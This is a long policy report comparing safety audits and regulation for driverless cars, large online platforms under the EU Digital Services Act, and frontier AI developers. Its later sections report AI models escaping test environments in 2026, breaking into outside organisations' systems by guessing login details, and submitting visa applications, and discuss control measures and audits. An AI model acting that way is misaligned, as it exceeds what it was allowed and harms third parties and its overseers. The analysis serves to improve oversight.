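In June 2026 the United Nations forum that writes common vehicle standards approved two sets of rules on automated driving. Both require a safety case showing that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approval authority or another assessor reviews the safety case. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the firm's safety management and reports on how the cars perform on the road than on tests with a pass mark, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

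The parts are meant to check one another. The last column of this table applies them to a hypothetical car whose domain includes freeways.

| Part of the rules | What the assessor wants to know | Example: closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of safety management | Can the firm find hazards and act on them? | Who hears about closures, and who can stop the freeway service? |
| Safety case | Is there a sound argument that the car is safe in its domain? | Evidence that the car recognises closures and stays out |
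| Simulation, track and road tests | Is the evidence credible? | Cones on a test track in a pattern new to the firm |
| Reporting in service | Does the argument still hold? | Number of times cars entered closed lanes |

If a car in service enters a closed lane, the report of that incident is evidence against a claim in the safety case. The firm then has to change the software or remove freeways from the operating domain, and the auditor can ask why the firm's own search missed the problem. The car must also carry a data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A recorder would help in a case like Cruise's, as long as the regulator can get the data without relying on the firm to present it.

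Neither set of rules binds manufacturers directly yet. The regulation on approving vehicles will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News had reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. The companion global technical regulation does not apply in a country until that country adopts it into law. The European Union has had its own rules since 2022, and the text on EUR-Lex already requires a safety management system and documents showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

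Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a car for stated locations and circumstances before it can drive itself. These limits amount to an operational design domain. The government judges safety against a statement of principles, which must be designed to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles will also inform how it assesses cars in use, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Act also makes it a crime for a firm to withhold safety information or give false information, so British prosecutors would have a clear charge to consider in a case like Cruise's.

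Most of this is not yet in operation. According to Digital Policy Alert, the part of the Act on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, except for its civil penalties and some procedural rules. The safety principles were still a draft when the government opened a consultation on them in June. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (Bourne, 2026) reports ten principles and a closing date of 9 September. The main authorisation scheme still needs detailed regulations, which the government aims to have in place in the second half of 2027.

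The "careful and competent" standard has no numerical threshold, and it could become as hard to apply as New Zealand's "undue dampness". But inspectors will be able to compare crash rates, so they will start from a better position than New Zealand's building inspectors did.

### Whether permissions could fence in a general-purpose model

A car's operation can be limited to a set area, and its satellite receiver can report its location whatever the driving software is doing. Road harm also has an agreed measure, injuries per mile. A general-purpose model has no natural boundary like location, and its failures can't be summed into one rate because nobody has agreed how to weigh an invented citation against a leaked medical record.

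If a regulator restricted what people could use a model for, the developer would have to guess each user's purpose from the text, often with the help of another model. Users can lie, and a nurse and someone planning an overdose may ask the same question about a dose of paracetamol. The restriction would then resemble the boundary of a construction zone, which moves and which an automated vehicle has to recognise for itself.

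Permissions are more promising because ordinary software outside the model can enforce them. A company could first let an agent read files, then edit copies of them, then make changes that a person approves, and finally make changes alone. It could require evidence at each stage, such as a long run of tasks without an unauthorised change. After widening the permissions, the company would have to collect new evidence, because the earlier record would not cover what the agent could now do. Waymo's record on city streets, similarly, could not establish whether its cars were safe on freeways.

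Permissions also interact in a way that roads mostly don't. An agent that can both read and send email can send private messages to a stranger, which it couldn't do with either permission alone. Ten separate permissions allow 1,024 combinations, so a regulator would do better to approve whole sets of permissions than individual ones.

An agent can still misuse a permission it needs for its job, as Waymo's cars did when they entered closed lanes on freeways they were allowed to use. Limits on actions also don't stop a model from giving out dangerous information, since one that can only write text could still explain how to make a poison.

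California could enforce its freeway ban because Waymo controls every car in its fleet. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a permission just as quickly. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, however, other people can run copies with whatever permissions they like, and neither the developer nor the regulator can recall those copies.

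## Online platforms: annual audits of open-ended social risks in the European Union

Regulators can judge a driverless taxi service by its injuries per mile, but there is no agreed measure of the harm a social network does to an election. The European Union's Digital Services Act still requires the largest online services to look for such harms every year and to pay an outside auditor to check how well they did. The first audit reports came out in late 2024. In August 2026 the EU brought ChatGPT under the same rules.

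### What the Act asks companies to look for

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the rules against them itself (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The designated services include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Wikipedia and the Chinese marketplaces AliExpress and Temu.

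Each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service. The Act groups these into illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm to minors, health and well-being. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, describes the duty as covering risks from how a service is built as well as how people use it. The company must therefore examine its advertising, its moderation and the recommender system that chooses what each user sees.

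Suppose a 14-year-old watches one dieting video on a video app, and the recommender shows her 40 more that evening. The Act does not mention dieting videos, but it covers risks to minors and to well-being, so the company is supposed to look for this harm.

### A year under the Act

The company first estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. It must do this at least once a year, and again before launching any feature that could have a critical effect on the risks. TikTok had to withdraw a rewards scheme from the EU in 2024 after skipping that step. The company must then reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The video app, for instance, might recommend no more than three dieting videos a day to anyone under 18.

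An auditor then checks whether the company has complied with the Act, and recommends a remedy for each breach. The company has a month to write down what it will do about the recommendations, or why it rejects them. Within three months of receiving the audit, it must publish the audit report, its own response and the risk assessment, though it can remove confidential details.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for auditors and requires them to reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. Accountants give the same level of assurance about a company's annual accounts, where people largely agree on what a correct figure would be. It is much less clear what would make an auditor highly confident that a company has found the risks it poses to elections.

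For each duty, the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means the company complies but could improve, according to EUR-Lex. One negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may issue a disclaimer instead of an opinion.

The company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must not have sold the company other services on the same subject in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. The fee can't depend on the result, and no auditor can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. These rules prevent a company from buying a good opinion outright, but it can still replace an auditor whose opinions it dislikes.

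### What the auditors found

Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). KPMG later compared the results of the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
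| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The last row looks alarming mainly because one breach is enough. If an audit covered 80 duties, and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, only 0.7% of services would have no negative opinions (0.94⁸⁰). In 2025 only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion. By December 2025, Temu and another pornography site, XNXX, had not published audits that were due.

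KPMG describes the change between the rounds as steady improvement, but it audited some of these companies, so it isn't a neutral observer. The percentages for single duties also exclude duties that auditors declined to judge. In the first round, 9 of the 19 services had at least one such duty, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025).

Auditors were strictest about duties they could check against a record. When someone reports illegal content, for example, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors can sample complaints and check the dates. In 2025, they gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of audit reports.

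The results were different for the open-ended duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert read all 19 of the first reports and found that only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative opinions on these duties. Auditors gave no opinion on the main risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They gave the other services positive opinions, often with comments in which they asked for clearer policies or better documentation.

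### Why auditors declined to judge

The Commission was investigating all four of those services. Holznagel (2025) reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY left 14 provisions of the Act out of its Facebook audit. EY reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence that contradicted EY's conclusions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach.

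Holznagel, a legal scholar, finds nothing in the Act that allows it. He points out that EY reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, cooperated fully, so Meta had not withheld evidence. Albert suspects that the audit firms feared being sued if the Commission later contradicted them. The Commission tends to investigate where it already suspects a breach, so the public loses the auditor's opinion where it would be most useful.

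In its 2024 audit of AliExpress, KPMG recommended clearer rules about when a new feature needs a fresh risk assessment, but gave no opinion on whether the company had properly assessed and reduced its risks. The Commission had opened an investigation into AliExpress that March. In June 2025, it reached the preliminary view that AliExpress had ignored how few resources it gave to moderation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*.

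In July 2026 the European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It found that AliExpress had not adequately checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and had overestimated how well its detection system worked (CDE Almería, *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it was considering its options (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026).

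The 2024 audit therefore missed the failure, although part of it would have been easy to look for. For example, if a marketplace's software flags 60,000 listings a day and a reviewer can check 300, the company needs 200 reviewers working each day. An accounting firm could compare that number with the payroll in an afternoon.

### X's change of auditor

X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four, for its first audit. FTI gave opinions on the risk duties, some of them negative, even though the Commission was investigating X. X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and it had counted this policy only as a safeguard. FTI thought X should also have asked whether leaving the posts up added to the risk. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not give it to FTI.

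X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. KPMG found that X received no negative opinion on any single duty in the 2025 round, though the overall opinion on X was negative because of the number of investigations.

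A company can have good reasons for changing auditors, and some EU laws require it to do so periodically. The Commission had not yet ruled on X's risk duties when Albert wrote in December 2025, so FTI's criticisms might have turned out to be wrong. But after changing auditors, X no longer received the negative opinions, even though it had not accepted the criticisms behind them. X could not have switched auditors under the rules tested in Gujarat, which did not let factories choose their own.

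### Benchmarks that the platforms wrote

An auditor needs a standard to judge against, but the Act uses many imprecise words, such as "timely". Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. For several duties, it used Meta's own definitions. Facebook took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours. It took "frequently" posting illegal content to mean seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours.

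An auditor can use these definitions to confirm that Facebook follows its own rules, but not that the rules satisfy the Act. Holznagel gives an example of a problem this approach misses. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that the setting on Facebook and Instagram did not stay on after a user chose it, but EY did not mention the problem.

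On systemic risks, the auditors mostly examined procedures. EY looked at the criteria YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, but apparently made no estimate of its own. It also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports. In the dieting example, an auditor could confirm that the company has a written method for scoring risks to teenagers without opening an account as a 14-year-old to see what the app recommends.

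The auditors have a partial defence. Much of the delegated regulation is about how a company assessed its risks, which encourages auditors to concentrate on process, and nobody has settled how much harm to public debate is too much. Holznagel accepts that auditors who interpret the Act themselves will sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but considers this an advantage. He is probably right, since conflicting interpretations would at least give the Commission something to resolve.

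Some effects are also easier to measure than the auditors' caution suggests. When the Commission investigated Temu, it had independent testers buy products from the site. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts a child could choke on. Temu's own assessment had relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated the risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

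The testers bought only certain kinds of product, so their results do not give a failure rate for the whole site. An auditor could estimate that rate by buying products at random. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen products were illegal, the true share would be between about 13% and 29%, with 95% confidence. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that an assessment calling the risk low was wrong. An auditor could not use test purchases like these to measure harm to an election.

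### Researchers as a second search

The Act lets researchers, as well as auditors, examine platforms. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks or check whether its safeguards work. They must be independent of commercial interests, and they choose their own questions. Other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, have a right to data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

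Steinzor wanted outsiders to be able to check offshore safety cases in a similar way. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access under the Act to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites, which could leave people with fewer sources of news.

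However, researchers' access to data depends on the platforms' cooperation. KPMG found no negative opinions on researcher access in the 2025 audits, but noted that the auditors had done limited testing. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

### Enforcement and repeated audits

The Commission can demand documents, order tests and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In January 2026, KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information from the Commission and 15 investigations, three of which had ended. The Commission found the problems at Temu and AliExpress without help from a published audit opinion. But it took 19 months to reach a decision on Temu and 28 on AliExpress, and shoppers could buy unsafe goods in the meantime.

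Defenders of the audits can also argue that the standards will improve with practice. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their own child protection with them. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site. Pornhub argues that such checks threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites.

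Guidelines help most with harms that regulators already understand. For newer harms, the assessments depend on how willing a company is to examine its own product. In 2026 Google added to its assessment the risks of people discussing suicide with AI or forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X was under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, may have made of people without their consent. In its assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but treated them mostly as images that people make elsewhere and post on X.

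Repeating risk assessments every year does not guarantee that the risks fall. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared on screens in the EU billions of times. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. In 2024 Meta's auditor had declined to judge the company's measures against scam advertisements. Meta can still contest the preliminary finding.

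### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for a yearly audit, give researchers access to data and publish a record of the advertisements it shows.

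The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Many people use ChatGPT without searching, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether the duties cover those conversations. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If it doesn't count, an auditor might examine ChatGPT's answer to a teenager's question about dieting only when ChatGPT searched the web for it, even though the teenager would see both kinds of answer in the same window. The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on the developers of the models.

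The accounting firms' refusal to judge algorithms would matter more for ChatGPT than it did for YouTube. An auditor who gives no opinion on YouTube's recommender can still examine how the company handles complaints and removes videos. ChatGPT's answers come from a model, so an auditor who gives no opinion on how the model behaves could say little about the main source of risk.

OpenAI's first audit will also arrive late, because the first 19 services published theirs about 19 months after designation, and at that pace OpenAI's would appear in spring 2028. The conversations that Williams and colleagues studied covered only eight months but involved four OpenAI models, so the audit may well describe models that most people no longer use.

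## Audit rules for frontier AI developers

The Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT only as a search engine. Other rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's rules are the most detailed. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and in September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

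In the summer of 2026, models from several developers got out of their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The incidents are an early test of whether these rules can deal with a failure that nobody planned for.

### Four named risks and a search for others

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

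The Code's safety rules, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory must also look for risks outside these four. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider past incidents, near misses, what it has learned from watching the model in use, and any warnings from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. It then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A systemic risk must, among other conditions, be specific to the most advanced abilities.

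That condition could let developers leave some real hazards off the list. Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes tries to guess a colleague's password when it can't open a file. If weaker models do the same, the developer could argue that the behavior is not specific to advanced abilities and omit it.

The signatory must test the model for each risk that stays on the list. The tests must include some "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour, which is the Code's most direct way of addressing failures that nobody has listed. But this testing is meant to help the signatory understand a risk already on the list. Someone studying cyberattacks may well find something unrelated, but the Code does not require a search with no set topic, like the one that found calculator hacking.

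The Code is also stricter about the named risks. For each one, the company must define measurable levels of danger and say what it will do when a model reaches them. For any other risk, the company may use "other appropriate" criteria if measurable levels are unsuitable. This is reasonable because it is hard to set a threshold for a newly noticed hazard, but it leaves auditors with the fewest measurable criteria for the newest hazards.

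### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Both the company's own staff and independent outside evaluators must normally test the model before release. They need enough time to do this, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. They may also need access to the model's internal activity and to a version without the usual safeguards.

A company can skip the outside tests if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it may still release the model.

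After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators resemble the researchers who can request data from online platforms. They may be more useful than pre-release evaluators for finding unlisted hazards, because they have more time.

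The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office:

| If the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that never checks its logs might never have to report. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in press coverage, police reports, social media and research papers, but these sources would not reveal an unnoticed failure on the company's own machines.

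### The Commission's powers since August

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. It can also demand information and access to models, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account the way the California DMV relied on Cruise's after the crash.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules had asked for a safety unit of 100. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties, so 36 people may be enough to read what those companies send, but are much less likely to be enough to test the models independently.

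The same experts also warned that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to monitor frontier AI development. They recommended a separate unit for it. To learn about unlisted hazards, a regulator needs someone who looks for them without waiting for a company's report.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

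SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The British offshore regulations, by contrast, set a threshold of five deaths or serious injuries, whatever the cause. SB 53 also requires the risk to be foreseeable, so a developer has no duty under this definition to plan for a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen.

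New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), or about 18 hours of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year.

A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

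The frameworks give a state clear commitments to enforce, because it can easily show when a developer has broken its own published promises. But the developer writes those promises, so an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its framework would be in the same position as EY when it judged Facebook by Facebook's own definition of "timely".

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

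1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
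4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

JPMorgan also had several layers of control, and it still approved a faulty model. Extra layers help only if each reviewer examines the evidence independently. If the internal team trusts the controls, the auditor trusts the team and the board trusts the auditor, the four layers give no more protection than the controls alone.

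The accord had no dates until the White House announced some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

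The schedule is awkward because the auditors will start work up to a month before the standards exist. They could help write the standards, but they would then be judging companies against their own advice. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the first controls are meant to stop models entering digital systems "in unexpected ways". That is a good aim, though this kind of failure was already widely known by then.

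The accord is voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump also said it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

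Pascal is right that the accord can't force anyone to do anything. Its dates still have some value, because on 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. A company that falsely told investors it had complied might also be sued.

| | EU AI Act and Code | State laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hazards | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | In California: weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; models entering other systems |
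| Search for unlisted hazards | A duty on the developer | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No specific duty |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No deadline |
| Legal force | Binding Act, voluntary Code | Binding | Voluntary |

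### Models that left their test environments

Developers test models for dangerous abilities in closed environments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped such an environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases and Meta had disclosed an incident.

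Google followed on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed login details, apparently treating the companies as part of the exercise. This looks more like a test with unclear limits than a model defying its developer, though the difference would have mattered little to the companies.

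The rules already covered this hazard in general terms. The EU's Code listed cyberattacks and loss of control as risks, and signatories had to guard against models that copied themselves out of secure storage or sabotaged the company. California's law mentioned models that evade control. But the Code's description of cyber risk is mostly about models making attacks easier for malicious people. In these incidents, nobody wanted to attack an outside organisation, and the harm came from safety testing. A developer could have worked carefully through the Code's four named risks and still have seen its test environment only as a precaution, without asking what would happen if it failed to contain a model.

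Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the breach. If the report is right, the breach is closer to the Nimrod case than to an unforeseen failure, because someone had raised the danger and the organisation had not dealt with it.

The public learned of each incident from the developer. The victim of a break-in can see that someone has entered its systems, but it can't easily tell that the intruder was a model in another company's test, because the developer has the logs that would show it. Outside searches worked for Volkswagen's cars and for contaminated melons, but without these logs outsiders have little evidence to start from.

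The EU's AI Office first reviewed documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily. It judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests became public in mid-October, almost three months after OpenAI's disclosure.

California's law might not have required a report, because a break-in that hurt nobody could easily fall outside the two relevant kinds of incident it lists. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

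In Washington, the leaders of the administration's AI task force warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force plans a system to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems, but it discussed no new rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Probably nobody would have listed that hazard in advance, which is a good reason to make companies report surprises of every kind and not just those that fit a legal category.

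### The reported plan for an EU investigation

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected any organisation in the EU.

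The Commission's wider questions to frontier developers resemble an auditor's. They cover external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts these incidents outside the Act's scope. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Signatories to the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. This supports the second view to some extent, though a voluntary code can't extend a law.

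The lawyers' reading is at least plausible, and if it prevails the Act will have a serious gap. An unreleased model that can reach the internet can hurt the public, and developers test a model's most dangerous abilities before adding all the safeguards. A legislature might exempt research because unreleased products, such as a new car on a test track, usually can't hurt the public, but that reason doesn't apply to these models.

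### What an auditor would examine

An audit limited to products on sale would have missed these incidents. In January 2026, six months before OpenAI's disclosure, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) argued that auditors should examine the whole company, because harm can arise even if a model never goes into a public product.

One proposal would have auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, they would check a developer's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

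Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The first three columns below summarise their scheme. The last gives an invented example, in which a developer claims that its test machines are not connected to the internet.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Feasible now? | Checking the test machines |
|---|---|---|---|
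| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides, about a particular system | Yes, the best of current practice | Read the company's description of the machines |
| AAL-2 | More non-public records, staff interviews and a view of the whole company | Yes, as a near-term goal | Inspect the network settings and ask engineers what worries them |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | No | Confirm that the logs of past tests are complete |
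| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No | Show that nobody has hidden a breach |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for unlisted hazards. An AAL-1 audit covers what the company already believes about itself, while AAL-2 lets the auditor talk to the engineers, who may know about problems nobody has written down. An auditor would have learned more from interviewing the Nimrod's crews and engineers than from reading its safety case.

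They also want the auditor to choose her own measures and widen the audit when something unexpected turns up. Findings would come with stated assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer held. If an auditor approved the invented test machines in March and an engineer connected them to a software library on the internet in April, the approval would end in April, whereas under an annual audit it would last until the following March.

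Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models or might sell audits, so they have an interest in more audits being done. The proposal acknowledges that its two highest levels are not yet possible, so no audit today can rule out that a frontier developer is hiding something important.

A more modest standard already exists for outside evaluators. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show how independent they were, what access they had and how openly they could report. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that AEF-1 covers access to the AI system, data and documents. It does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

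AEF-1 is still useful to anyone reading a test report. Its checklist would help them distinguish an evaluator who had two days with a finished product from one who had two months with an unrestricted version, even if both reported finding no serious problems. But an evaluator could meet the standard in full without learning how the company's test machines connect to the internet.

### Auditing whether staff understand their own systems

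An audit of records relies on somebody at the company understanding the work behind them, which is becoming less certain. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quote an Anthropic employee who on some days realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed that auditors test the people as well as the system. They call this a comprehension audit, and it works somewhat like the oral examination for a doctorate:

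1. An independent auditor watches the company's research and picks one contribution, such as a change to the way it trains a model. The contribution may be the work of hundreds of AI agents, but some person or team must be responsible for it.
2. The auditor studies the contribution and then questions those responsible, who can't use AI during the meeting. The group has to understand all the key aspects between them, though no single person has to know everything.
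3. The auditor grades their understanding. They need a thorough grasp of the design and of how the code behaves, and a good knowledge of the findings and analysis.
4. If they fail, they stop developing the contribution and hold any release that depends on it until they have put the failure right. They can appeal.
5. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

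Suppose a team has had AI agents rebuild the test environment from the earlier example. The auditor asks which outside services the machines can reach and how the team knows. If the team can only answer that the agents reported everything was secure, it fails, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The auditor can find this problem without anticipating the leak, because she only needs to notice that nobody can explain the boundary.

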